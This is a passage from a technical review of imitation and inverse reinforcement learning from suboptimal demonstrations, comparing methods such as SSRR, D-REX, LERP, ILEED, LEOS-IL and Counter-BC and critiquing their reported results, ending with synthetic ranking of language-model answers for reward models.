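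The loss makes a large difference on Ant, where SSRR reaches 0.97 and D-REX only 0.20 with the same Noisy-AIRL runs. But SSRR's result also depends on the better data, since it reaches only 0.62 with standard AIRL. D-REX, by contrast, does best on Ant with a cloned policy. This may be because D-REX uses only the runs, while SSRR also uses the initial reward, which Noisy-AIRL is meant to improve.

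HalfCheetah is less informative because most combinations work. SSRR reaches 0.92 with AIRL and 0.94 with Noisy-AIRL, compared with 0.85 for D-REX with a cloned policy.

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract average correlations of about 0.95 for SSRR and 0.75 for prior work. D-REX with its usual cloned policies averages only 0.48 across the three robots. The average reaches 0.75 only if Hopper's −0.02 is replaced by the 0.80 that the D-REX loss achieved with AIRL runs. This substitution favors D-REX, but it hides how much of the improvement on Hopper came from replacing the cloned policy.

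### Policies and a table-tennis robot

SSRR's policies achieved returns of 2,853 on HalfCheetah and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619 and 2,185 for D-REX. Across the three robots, Chen and colleagues report average improvements of about 200% over the demonstrations and 90% over D-REX. They trained SSRR's policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, as they did for their D-REX baseline. The five SSRR correlations varied little, with standard deviations of 0.025 on HalfCheetah and 0.006 on Ant, so picking the best reward may not have raised the correlation much.

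They also taught a physical robot a topspin strike in table tennis from five demonstrations. The learned policy succeeded in 75% of attempts. According to the abstract, its returns were 32% faster than the user's and had 40% more topspin.

The claim about spin is hard to match with the detailed results, in which the ball's vertical acceleration rose by 14%. That acceleration is an indirect measure of topspin, which pushes the ball downwards along with gravity. The part due to spin may therefore have risen by more than 14%, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also uses ten successful strikes and leaves out the failures. It is good evidence that the robot could hit faster than its teacher, but the robot also missed a quarter of the balls, so it hadn't clearly improved overall.

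### A scale learned from the same demonstrations

SSRR is somewhat circular. It uses a reward learned from suboptimal demonstrations to estimate how much noise harms performance, then uses that estimate to learn a new reward that should lead to better performance than the demonstrations.

In AIRL's ideal outcome, the policy matches the demonstrator so well that the discriminator can only guess. D is then ½ everywhere, so f(s, a) = log π(a|s). Fu and colleagues show that this is a valid reward if the demonstrator is optimal, although it can merely encourage mimicry when the environment changes. If the demonstrator is suboptimal, f measures how typical an action is of them. In the room with the rug, someone who always takes the wide detour would teach AIRL to score the wide detour above the close one.

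Suppose that in every state the demonstrator chooses one of four actions 91% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. The rewards are log 0.91 = −0.09 for the usual action and log 0.03 = −3.51 for the rest. The average reward per step is then −0.40 without noise and −2.65 for random behaviour. At 50% noise it is −1.53, halfway between the two. So in this idealised case the estimated curve is a straight line whatever the task's true reward. Real curves can bend because noise changes which states a run visits and because AIRL never fully converges, but those bends needn't match the true decline in performance.

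An error that doubles every target in the curve is harmless, because it doubles the learned reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. But a wrong x₀ or k changes the relative distances between the targets at different noise levels, which the curve was measured to capture.

To test how much the curve matters, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, first trained the new reward to reproduce the AIRL estimates directly, without the curve. On HalfCheetah, the three resulting policies returned between −334 and −248, while the demonstrations averaged 1,085. On Hopper, they returned between 1,007 and 1,024, compared with 1,130 for the demonstrations. A Hopper robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn about as much as these policies from the survival bonus alone. The AIRL estimates alone are evidently not a good target.

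Cui and colleagues then fitted other curves to the same estimates. For HalfCheetah, they also tried four curves with hand-chosen parameters, which don't use the initial reward. All four fall from 1 without noise to about 0 at full noise. The table shows average true returns over three runs.

| Target curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,917 | 1,149 | 3,376 |
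| Straight line | 2,447 | 821 | 4,947 |
| Quadratic | 1,630 | 775 | 2,521 |
| Exponential | 2,529 | 476 | 2,046 |

On Hopper, the straight line and the exponential worked better than the sigmoid for learning a reward, even though the sigmoid fit the true curve of an optimal policy better. On HalfCheetah, every curve chosen by hand did better on average than its fitted counterpart. These results mostly remove the practical worry about circularity for these robots, because the method works without a scale from the initial reward, but they also remove much of the reason to measure the curve.

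The runs vary too much to rank the curves with confidence. The fitted sigmoid on HalfCheetah, for example, produced returns of 1,727, 2,419 and −699. Targets between 0 and 1 also change the size of the rewards, which may affect the results because reinforcement learning algorithms are often sensitive to reward size. Cui and colleagues didn't test Ant, where SSRR's loss had shown its clearest advantage over D-REX.

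"Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression" suggests that SSRR works because its reward drops steeply when noise appears, but the paper's own results don't support the emphasis on steepness. Among the curves chosen by hand, the straight line has the gentlest initial slope and produced the best policies, while the exponential has the steepest and produced the worst. The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that the curve forces the new reward to treat noisier behaviour as worse, which D-REX's ranking does too.

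Their study also weakens the case for using correlation to measure success. The HalfCheetah reward that led to a return of −699 had a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward. Another reward, based on a hand-chosen exponential, had a correlation of 0.98 and led to a return of −397. Correlation is measured on the trajectories in a test set, but training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the learned reward overvalues.

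Cui and colleagues added a term to AIRL to reduce the procedure to a single stage. The term penalises the reward unless runs below a chosen noise level score higher than runs above it. This version, Aux-AIRL, returned 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for their AIRL baseline. Even the baseline beat the demonstrator on HalfCheetah, by more than SSRR with a fitted sigmoid did on average. Cui and colleagues caution that both tasks reward running faster, an objective that is easy to extrapolate.

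### Reruns by other teams

Other researchers found smaller gains from SSRR. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, averaged three runs per method without selecting the best. SSRR's average return was 1,991 on HalfCheetah and 1,477 on Hopper, compared with 1,724 and 1,316 for D-REX. The standard deviations for SSRR were 734 and 584, so these differences could easily be chance. SSRR's rewards correlated better with the true reward, especially on Hopper, where the correlation was 0.82 for SSRR and 0.41 for D-REX. Li and colleagues couldn't get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari games, which they think is probably because AIRL works poorly with images.

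Their own method uses the distance between noise levels without fitting a curve. It assumes that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the difference between their policies. For noisy copies of one policy, that difference is proportional to the gap in ε. A network learns similar representations for runs with similar noise levels, and a D-REX ranking loss determines which run should score higher. The method averaged 4,956 on HalfCheetah and 2,073 on Hopper, compared with 1,898 and 1,421 without the distance term, so distance information seems useful even under this crude linear assumption.

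Li and colleagues support the assumption with a bound, but it only limits how large the difference in return can be. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times the distance between the policies. Discounted returns can't differ by more than 200 in this setting, so the bound is uninformative once the distance exceeds 0.01. The evidence for proportionality therefore comes from the experiments.

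*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gave SSRR and D-REX a harder test, mixing equal shares of demonstrations from five policies that ranged from optimal to worse than random. On Ant, SSRR averaged −105 and D-REX −2,468, while an optimal policy earned 4,787. On a simulated arm that had to carry a bottle past an obstacle, SSRR averaged −2,078. The penalty for dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle is 2,000 points, so this average implies that the arm almost always failed.

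Zhang and colleagues point out that adding noise to a demonstration that is worse than random needn't make it worse, so the rankings can be wrong. The objection is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the result on Ant. AIRL averaged 3,016 there on the same mixture, far better than random behaviour, so noise should have made its policy worse. SSRR starts from AIRL, so its later stages seem to have turned a competent policy into a useless one. The cause could be the fitted curve, the new reward or how Zhang and colleagues set up SSRR, which they were using as a baseline.

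### Worsening a policy systematically

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, who developed SSRR, argue in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) that the effect of random noise depends on when it occurs. If a robot is idle for the first two seconds, random actions then do little harm, but the same actions during a difficult manoeuvre can ruin the run.

Suppose only one of the twelve steps in a room crossing matters, because it takes the robot through a narrow gate. At ε = 0.2, a random action replaces that step 20% of the time, and since there are four possible moves, a quarter of those random actions are still correct. So 85% of the noisy runs get through the gate, but SSRR gives them the same target as the 15% that don't.

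Random noise also produces only part of the range of bad behaviour. A cheetah that acts randomly stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards gets even less reward. A reward network trained only on behaviour that is random or better may not learn to penalise anything worse.

Their alternative, Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression (S3RR), trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of degradation instead of adding noise to a single policy. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of making the policies progressively worse:

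- They reduced the number of demonstrations from ten to six, three and one, and assigned these the degradation levels 0, 0.44, 0.78 and 1.
- They reduced the number of layers in the policy and discriminator networks from five to one, keeping each layer very small (four units for HalfCheetah and eight for Ant).
- They penalised the absolute size of the policy's weights, which pushes many of them to zero, with penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 100.

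The rest of the procedure is the same as in SSRR, with the degradation level in place of ε. The best demonstrations had returns of 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant.

| Method of degradation | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Fewer layers | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
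| Random actions (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

Sparser weights produced a HalfCheetah policy whose return was 644% of the best demonstration's, compared with 229% for SSRR. The policy's return was therefore about 2.8 times SSRR's. Chen and colleagues describe it as 415% better, but 415 is the difference between the two percentages. The SSRR results appear to be those from 2020, when the best demonstrations had different returns, so the two methods probably didn't start from the same data.

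On Ant, all three systematic methods failed, with nearly equal returns of about 950. The standard Ant reward includes 1 point per step for staying upright, so an ant would earn roughly that much by standing still for 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower correlations may explain the failure. They can't be the whole explanation, because the same correlation, 0.941, led to a return of 956 on Ant with fewer demonstrations and 2,853 on HalfCheetah with random actions. Again, these policies came from the reward with the highest true correlation in each set of trials.

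The results for sparser weights show how hard it is to choose a degradation method in advance. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL performed well with penalty coefficients of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with 10. The policy at degradation level 1, which was supposed to be the worst, was therefore better than the one at 0.75, so the curve was fitted to targets in the wrong order. The researchers conclude that probably no single degradation method suits every task. Training a new policy for each level also multiplies the computation.

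## Modelling the demonstrator's own errors

D-REX, SSRR and S3RR all imitate a flawed demonstrator and then make the imitation worse in a controlled way. None of them models the demonstrator's original flaws, so a habit present in every demonstration can end up in the learned reward. Other researchers have modelled the flaws themselves, since a learner with a model of how a person's errors arise could infer from the person's actions what they were trying to do.

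### Goals and errors can trade places

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour alone can't reveal how a demonstrator errs. The learner knows neither the reward nor the planner, which is the process that turns a reward into behaviour, and many pairs of the two explain the same behaviour equally well.

Take the person who always steers the robot along the wide detour, for a return of 8 when 10 was available. Here are four explanations:

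- They want a short route that avoids the rug, but they swing too wide because the joystick is twitchy.
- They plan perfectly and like wide detours.
- They hate wide detours and always do what they like least.
- They want nothing at all and follow a fixed route.

All four predict the same crossings, however many the learner records.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. An explanation that predicts the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last three explanations need only that description and a short instruction, such as "treat this as the goal" or "treat this as the opposite of the goal". They are about as simple as an explanation can be, and the true explanation about the joystick may well be longer.

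The D-REX assumption that noise makes behaviour worse rules out two explanations of the demonstrations. The demonstrator can't be someone who always does what they like least, because random actions would raise that person's return. Nor can they be someone who wants nothing, because noise would make no difference to that person's return. But the assumption can't rule out a demonstrator who loves wide detours, because noise takes the robot off the detour and lowers the return under that reward too.

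### Near-identical routes

The usual model of errors, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, applies the Luce rule to whole trajectories. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) criticises how this model treats similar options.

Suppose a person can pass an obstacle by one path on the left or by any of nine almost identical paths on the right, and all ten have the same return. The Luce rule gives each path a probability of 10%, so it predicts that the person goes left 10% of the time. Most people would probably see two options and go left about half the time. The count of ten is also arbitrary, and a learner that listed 90 paths on the right would predict that the person goes left only about 1% of the time.

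This miscount distorts the learned reward. If the person goes left half the time, a learner with β = 1 assigns the left path a reward log 9, or about 2.2 points, higher, because that gap makes one path as likely to be chosen as nine others combined.

LESS takes the similarity between options into account. In a simple version of such a correction, the similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is 1 for identical paths and 0 for completely different ones, and the learner uses

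P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summed over all paths ξ′, including ξ itself.

If the nine paths on the right are identical, the formula divides each one's weight by 9, and the predicted share of left turns is 50%. If their pairwise similarity is 0.8, the divisor is 7.4 and the predicted share is 45%. If none of the paths are similar, the formula reduces to the Luce rule.

Whether a model of the demonstrator needs this correction depends on how people err. Someone who picks a side and then drives is choosing between two options, so the number of paths on each side shouldn't matter. But if the errors are tremors along the way, the number should count, because the robot will go through a wide gap with room for many paths more often than through a narrow one. Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on user demonstrations for a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, where a person can make the same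 movement in many slightly different ways.

### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Using a single β also assumes that everyone errs to the same degree. Suppose an expert with β = 1 and a novice with β = 0.1 each cross the room many times. On each crossing, one of the three routes is closed, so they choose between the other two. The table shows what happens when a learner pools equal amounts of data from both people and converts their choices into reward gaps using β = 1.

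| Choice | True gap | Expert picks the better route | Novice picks the better route | Pooled | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close or wide detour | 2 | 88.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| Wide detour or rug | 6 | 99.8% | 64.6% | 82.2% | 1.53 |

The true gaps differ by a factor of 3, but the inferred gaps differ by a factor of only 1.7. Changing β rescales both gaps together, so no single value of β can restore the true ratio. The ratio matters if an attempt at the close detour sometimes ends on the rug. Under the true reward, the attempt is worth making only if it succeeds at least 75% of the time, but under a reward fitted to all three pooled comparisons, the threshold is about 63%.

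Even with one demonstrator, a wrong β can mislead a learner that has little data. Suppose the learner is comparing the true reward with one under which the rug is harmless and the straight path is worth 14, and the person chooses the straight path over the close detour once. With β = 0.1, this choice favours the harmless-rug reward by about 2 to 1. With β = 1, the ratio is about 2,900 to 1, because a near-perfect driver would hardly ever cross the rug under the true reward. A driver whose real β is 0.1 would do so 31% of the time. Overestimating someone's skill therefore makes the learner treat their slips as preferences, while underestimating it mostly increases the amount of data the learner needs.

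One remedy is to measure the person's skill on tasks where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that estimate parameters such as the inverse temperature this way, including one by Ghosal and colleagues (2023). Known goals remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, as long as the person errs in the same way on the new task.

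The estimate may have to be very accurate. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues' result that, with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Even with unlimited data, the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the optimal action more often than any other, which someone who usually takes the wide detour does not do.

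Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill without known goals. Their method, ILEED, learns one policy π for everybody together with an expertise score for each demonstrator, which can vary from state to state. As *Imitating the Imperfect* describes the model, demonstrator i takes action a in state s with probability

ρᵢ(s) · π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|,

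where ρᵢ(s) is the expertise score and |A| is the number of actions. This is the formula for the noisy clone in D-REX, with ε = 1 − ρᵢ(s). But ILEED assumes that the noise is already in the data and estimates how much each person contributed.

Suppose at one junction with four possible moves, Ann heads for the detour 70% of the time and makes each of the other three moves 10% of the time. Ben heads for the detour 40% of the time and makes each of the other three 20% of the time. If the detour is the right choice, Ann's expertise is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2.

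A third demonstrator, Carol, drives onto the rug every time. With equal data from all three and one score per person, the most probable explanation is that driving onto the rug is correct, Carol is a perfect expert, and Ann and Ben act at random. Carol's consistency outweighs Ann's and Ben's data because the model includes only one kind of error, uniform randomness, and she shows none of it.

Beliaev and colleagues report that their method outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot manipulation, grid worlds and chess, and improved final reward by 7% on average and by up to 60%. The learned policy can outperform the best demonstrator, which is plausible when skills differ by state. For example, it might learn openings from one chess player and endgames from another. The method learns a policy rather than a reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating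 Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the idea to reward learning.

### Errors in judging the reward

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, place the error in the demonstrator's estimate of the reward. Their demonstrator acts optimally, but for

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + b·g,

where r is the true reward, g is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, and b sets the size of the error. (The paper writes β for b.) The draws are independent across actions, and the demonstrator makes new ones at every choice.

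Huo and colleagues approximate the value that the demonstrator sees in an action as Q*(s, a) + b·g/(1 − γ). Here Q* is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and γ is the discount factor. The demonstrator picks the action with the highest perceived value, so the Gumbel derivation of the logistic curve applies and gives

π(a|s) = exp(λQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ*(s, a′)), with λ = (1 − γ)/b.

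This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to single actions, with λ as the inverse temperature. Misjudged rewards lead to the same formula as random slips here because the misjudgements are assumed to be independent and short-lived. The model doesn't cover a driver who always believes that crossing the rug carries no penalty, since that driver makes the same error at every step.

The factor of 1/(1 − γ) is also hard to reconcile with those assumptions. It is correct if one misjudgement persists at every later step. If the demonstrator makes new, independent errors at each step, the later ones average out and mainly the current one affects the choice. The form is exponential in both cases, but with independent errors λ would be 100 times larger at γ = 0.99.

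The paper then derives a sufficient condition for a learned policy to beat the demonstrations. Unlike the condition in D-REX, it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features:

optimal return − demonstrations' return > [2√2·R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √(average of Φ − λΨ).

R_max is the largest possible absolute reward, and Φ and Ψ are positive quantities that depend on the state and on Q*. The average is over the states that the optimal policy visits, and λ now refers to the learned policy. The condition is easier to meet with poorer demonstrations, a shorter task, or a larger λ. Huo and colleagues interpret a large λ as a learned reward close to the true one.

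The condition provides a very weak numerical guarantee. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is about 28,000, but no two policies can differ in discounted return by more than 200. So the condition can hold only if the average under the root is below 0.00005.

The most practical part of the theory concerns the distance between noise levels. For two coefficients bᵢ > bⱼ, Huo and colleagues show that an upper bound on the difference in return grows with √(bᵢ − bⱼ). They carry this over to the random actions of D-REX, where the bound grows with

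w = √(log εᵢ − log εⱼ).

This step treats noise in the reward as equivalent to noise in the actions, which is only roughly true. With reward noise, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, but D-REX replaces actions regardless of how much reward is lost.

Since only the ratio of the noise levels matters, going from 1% to 2% noise gives the same w as going from 50% to 100%. SSRR's sigmoid has almost the opposite shape, with a flat top where the first few per cent of noise make little difference. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because w describes an upper bound, but Huo and colleagues then use it as if it described the actual difference.

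Their method, LERP, divides the difference in predicted returns by w before applying the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(less noisy run is better) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(difference in predicted return)/w)].

The printed loss swaps the two runs, which is presumably a misprint because it would reward noise. A pair at 75% and 95% noise has w = 0.49, and a pair at 5% and 95% has w = 1.72, so the second pair needs a predicted gap 3.5 times as large for the same loss.

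This partly fixes the midpoint problem. Suppose three runs have 5%, 10% and 95% noise, and the outer two returns are fixed 10 points apart. D-REX puts the middle run halfway between them. LERP puts it 39% of the way down, which is still a large drop for five percentage points of noise.

Huo and colleagues tested LERP on five simulated robots and seven Atari games. They averaged nine trials per method, which is fairer than reporting the best of three. They also tried a version of LERP that, following LESS, based its weights on the similarity between states and actions.

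| Robot | Cloned policy | D-REX | LESS weights | LERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 393 | 908 | 356 | 1,107 |
| Hopper | 973 | 1,541 | 2,347 | 2,809 |
| Ant | 697 | 395 | 684 | 613 |
| Walker2d | 233 | 1,494 | −7 | 1,826 |
| Humanoid | 201 | 437 | 444 | 634 |

LERP beat D-REX on all five robots and on six of the seven games. On Kung Fu Master, for example, it scored 19,520 against D-REX's 9,570. The exception was Q*bert, where D-REX scored 27,968 against LERP's 9,623, though loopholes in that game make high scores hard to interpret. On Ant, all three learned rewards produced worse policies than plain cloning. The similarity weights greatly improved on D-REX's result on Hopper but failed completely on Walker2d.

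The weighting also helped the reward networks pick the less noisy run in pairs they hadn't seen. Their accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.7% overall, and from 76.3% to 82.0% on pairs with similar noise levels, where the choice of w should matter most.

But a policy could perform well even when the reward it was trained on was inaccurate. LERP produced the best Hopper policy in the comparison. Yet when Huo and colleagues used its learned reward to score trajectories from a better agent, the scores had a correlation of −0.62 with the true return, so the reward tended to rank the better trajectories lower.

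### Learning how people err from known goals

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without specifying a model of the demonstrator's errors. They train it on behaviour collected from many tasks whose rewards they know. Given some trajectories from a new task and a state to evaluate, the network predicts the reward for that state, and reinforcement learning then uses the predicted rewards to learn a policy.

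If a sufficiently flexible network is trained on enough data with a mean squared error loss, its prediction converges to the average reward over all the goals that could have produced the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this and show that maximising this average reward also maximises the expected true return. The network can therefore correct for a person who always stops one tile to the left of the goal, because it learns to infer that the goal is one tile to the right of where the person stops.

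They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four kinds of scripted demonstrator:

- Noisy demonstrators moved towards the goal but took a random action with a fixed probability at each step.
- "Psychic" demonstrators headed reliably for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal.
- "Hard" demonstrators circled around a wrong place.
- Gesturing demonstrators reached towards the goal in a task that required picking up an object and placing it there, which they never did.

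For most tests, the training data contained 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. Each final policy's score was the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it closed, averaged over 30 trials.

Policies trained on rewards learned from gestures alone scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored 0 or less. When demonstrators circled the wrong place, the method scored 0.93 on the simple reaching task, compared with 0.96 for the true reward.

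The method coped with a lot of random noise, including demonstrators that acted randomly 87% of the time. But it did substantially better with behaviour that was consistently wrong, provided that the error was invertible, meaning that different goals still produced different behaviour. Usually the reverse is true, and learners such as a Boltzmann learner or ILEED can manage random errors but are more likely to be misled by consistent ones. Once the method has learned the pattern of a consistent error from demonstrations with known goals, the error loses no information about new goals, whereas random noise hides part of the goal from any learner.

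The method needs a lot of labelled training data. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score for the circling demonstrators fell from 0.93 to 0.50 on reaching and from 0.78 to 0.02 on picking and placing. When the labelled states didn't cover all the states a policy might reach, some learned rewards had false peaks that the policy exploited. New demonstrators must also err in the same way as those in the training data. Scripted demonstrators do this by design, but people may not if they improve, get tired or use a different joystick.

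### Demonstrations as near misses

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, use neither known goals nor a reward. They assume that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error, a = a* + e, and that the intended actions follow a simpler pattern than the recorded ones. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the learner replace each recorded action with any other action within a distance Δ. It trains the policy π to minimise

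Σ Σ −π̂(a′|s) · log π(a′|s),

where the outer sum runs over the recorded pairs of state and action, the inner sum runs over the actions a′ within Δ of the recorded one, and π̂ is π rescaled so that its probabilities over those nearby actions add up to 1.

The loss is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on any one action within the permitted distance Δ of the demonstrated action. A smooth network usually outputs similar actions in similar states, so the policy tends to be consistent. Suppose a driver's headings on a straight stretch are 80°, 95°, 88° and 101°. With Δ = 15°, a constant heading of 90° is within the permitted distance of all four. At Δ = 0, the method becomes ordinary behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the variation in the driver's headings.

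Counter-BC assumes that the intended behaviour is simpler than the demonstrated behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows where this assumption fails. A driver who intends to steer to 90° but always goes 10° too far steers consistently to 100°, which is just as simple. Counter-BC can therefore remove irregular errors but not consistent ones.

Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 people to perform three simulated tasks and play air hockey by controlling a real robot arm. Each participant recorded two minutes of air hockey, including missed and off-centre shots. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples of 200 to 3,200 state-action pairs, or 10 to 160 seconds of play. Across 50 rounds of training per method, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning and two methods designed for imperfect data.

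In the simulations, its average improvement over ordinary cloning was 10% at driving through an intersection, 39% at balancing a pole and 2,370% at car racing. The car racing figure is probably so large because the cloned driver made very little progress. On an existing dataset of six people teaching a robot to sort cans, the improvement was 21%.

The statistical tests compare training runs that drew on the same 20 people, so they give little evidence of how results would vary with a different group. One comparison method was a simplified version of ILEED that had no information about which person supplied which data, and Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that this may have hurt its performance.

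As with β, someone has to choose Δ. Sagheb and Losey recommend 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for novices, after scaling the actions to a sphere of radius 1. If Δ is much larger than the real errors, Counter-BC can do worse than ordinary cloning because it smooths away details of the task. When there are two good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side, it will probably learn only one.

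### Separating good actions from bad ones

*Imitating the Imperfect* treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture from two sources, an optimal policy and some unknown worse policy. It drops the assumption that errors are random or close to the intended action. A share αᵢ of demonstrator i's data comes from the optimal policy. The method, LEOS-IL, estimates these shares and the probability that each state-action pair came from the optimal policy.

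It does this by training a classifier to predict who produced each action. Suppose two demonstrators provide equal amounts of data, and their shares of optimal actions are 0.9 and 0.1. An optimal action then has a 90% probability of coming from the first demonstrator, and a suboptimal one has a 10% probability, so the classifier's prediction of who acted also indicates how good the action was. Because the shares are unknown, the method starts with random ones, scores the actions, updates the shares by counting how many of each demonstrator's actions look optimal, and repeats. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to seek high scores, and continues to update the scores during training.

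Because of the ambiguity between goals and errors, the method can separate two groups of actions but can't identify which group is good. If we swap the two policies and replace every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ, the data stay exactly the same. An expert therefore checks a few actions. The main experiments used five checked actions, and one worked about as well.

The experiments used six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 state-action pairs each. Their shares of optimal data ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from only 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The last column shows GAIL trained on the optimal data alone, which a real user couldn't isolate.

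| Robot and optimal shares | ILEED | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Ant, 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.05 to 0.15 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |

LEOS-IL clearly beat the methods that had the same data, but it didn't surpass the best behaviour in that data, which came from the optimal policy and had a return of 6,766 on Ant and 15,948 on HalfCheetah. It found the good demonstrations among the bad ones rather than extrapolating beyond demonstrations that were all mediocre.

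The simulated mixture was also unusually easy to separate. Its two sources were an early and a final version of the same agent, whereas a person's good and bad moments probably overlap much more. The initial scores were over 99.9% accurate when the shares were widely spread, but the initial estimates were too high when the shares were close together. On Ant, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.246 instead of from 0.05 to 0.15, and nearly half of the actions labelled optimal were not optimal. Updating the scores during reinforcement learning corrected most of these mistakes.

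The paper objects to D-REX because performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, especially in complex tasks. It doesn't test this claim or include D-REX in its comparisons. Better evidence comes from the clones that get stuck without a little noise and the policies that start out worse than random.

LEOS-IL also assumes, while training the policy, that a fixed fraction of the data is optimal. The experiments set this fraction to the true average share, which a user wouldn't know. Guessing too low did little harm. In the low-skill test on Ant, where the true average was 0.1, a guess of 0.05 gave a return of 5,888, while a guess of 0.2 gave only 1,757. A second setting, the expected skill in the environment where the scores will be used, worked best at 0.5 in both tests. In the low-skill test, LEOS-IL labelled every demonstration as suboptimal at 0.4 and as optimal at 0.9.

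## Deliberately worsened examples in robot and language-model training

LEOS-IL must identify which recorded actions were bad. A learner can avoid that problem by producing the bad examples itself, as D-REX does with random actions. From 2023 on, researchers applied the same idea to large language models and to reward models for robots.

Random noise is a poor way to make worse examples of text. Replacing a fifth of the words in an answer with random ones produces gibberish, which a reward model could detect from the grammar alone, without learning what makes one fluent answer better than another. Researchers therefore needed examples that were worse in more realistic ways, and some reason to believe that they were worse.

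### Ranking answers by the model that wrote them

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked answers by their source, assuming that larger models and prompts with more or better example conversations produce better answers. For each of 10,000 questions, they collected answers from five versions of LLaMA, a family of language models not yet trained to act as assistants. They then trained a reward model on pairs of these answers with the Bradley-Terry loss.

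Kim and colleagues admit that their assumptions are "often wrong" for individual answers and that the resulting errors made training unstable, so they added two filters. The first removed evasive answers, such as those containing "I don't know", and pairs in which the supposedly better answer was suspiciously short. The second kept a pair only if another reward model, trained on votes from a question-and-answer website, agreed with the assumed order. The filters left 13,687 pairs.

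They also checked whether the ranking held on average. GPT-4 compared each version's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on the outputs of a commercial assistant. It judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order.

| Assumed rank | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3, improved by hand | 77 | 13 | 70 |
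| 2 | 30 billion | 5, ordinary | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3, ordinary | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, ordinary | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, ordinary | 12 | 15 | 133 |

The order is clear at the top, but this test can't separate the last two versions. A label that puts one of them above the other therefore carries little information. Model size alone is also an unreliable basis for ranking. With the improved examples, the smallest model won 52 times, more than the largest model did with ordinary examples. This conflict doesn't arise in the ranking itself, where only the largest model received the improved examples.

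These averages don't show how many individual pairs were in the wrong order, but removing the filters gives indirect evidence. On a benchmark of human preferences, the reward model was right 65.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63.3% without the second reward model and to 55.5% without the rules about evasive and short answers. The last figure is below the 59.4% scored by always choosing the longer answer, so the assumed order was a poor training signal until the researchers added their own ideas about what a bad answer looks like.

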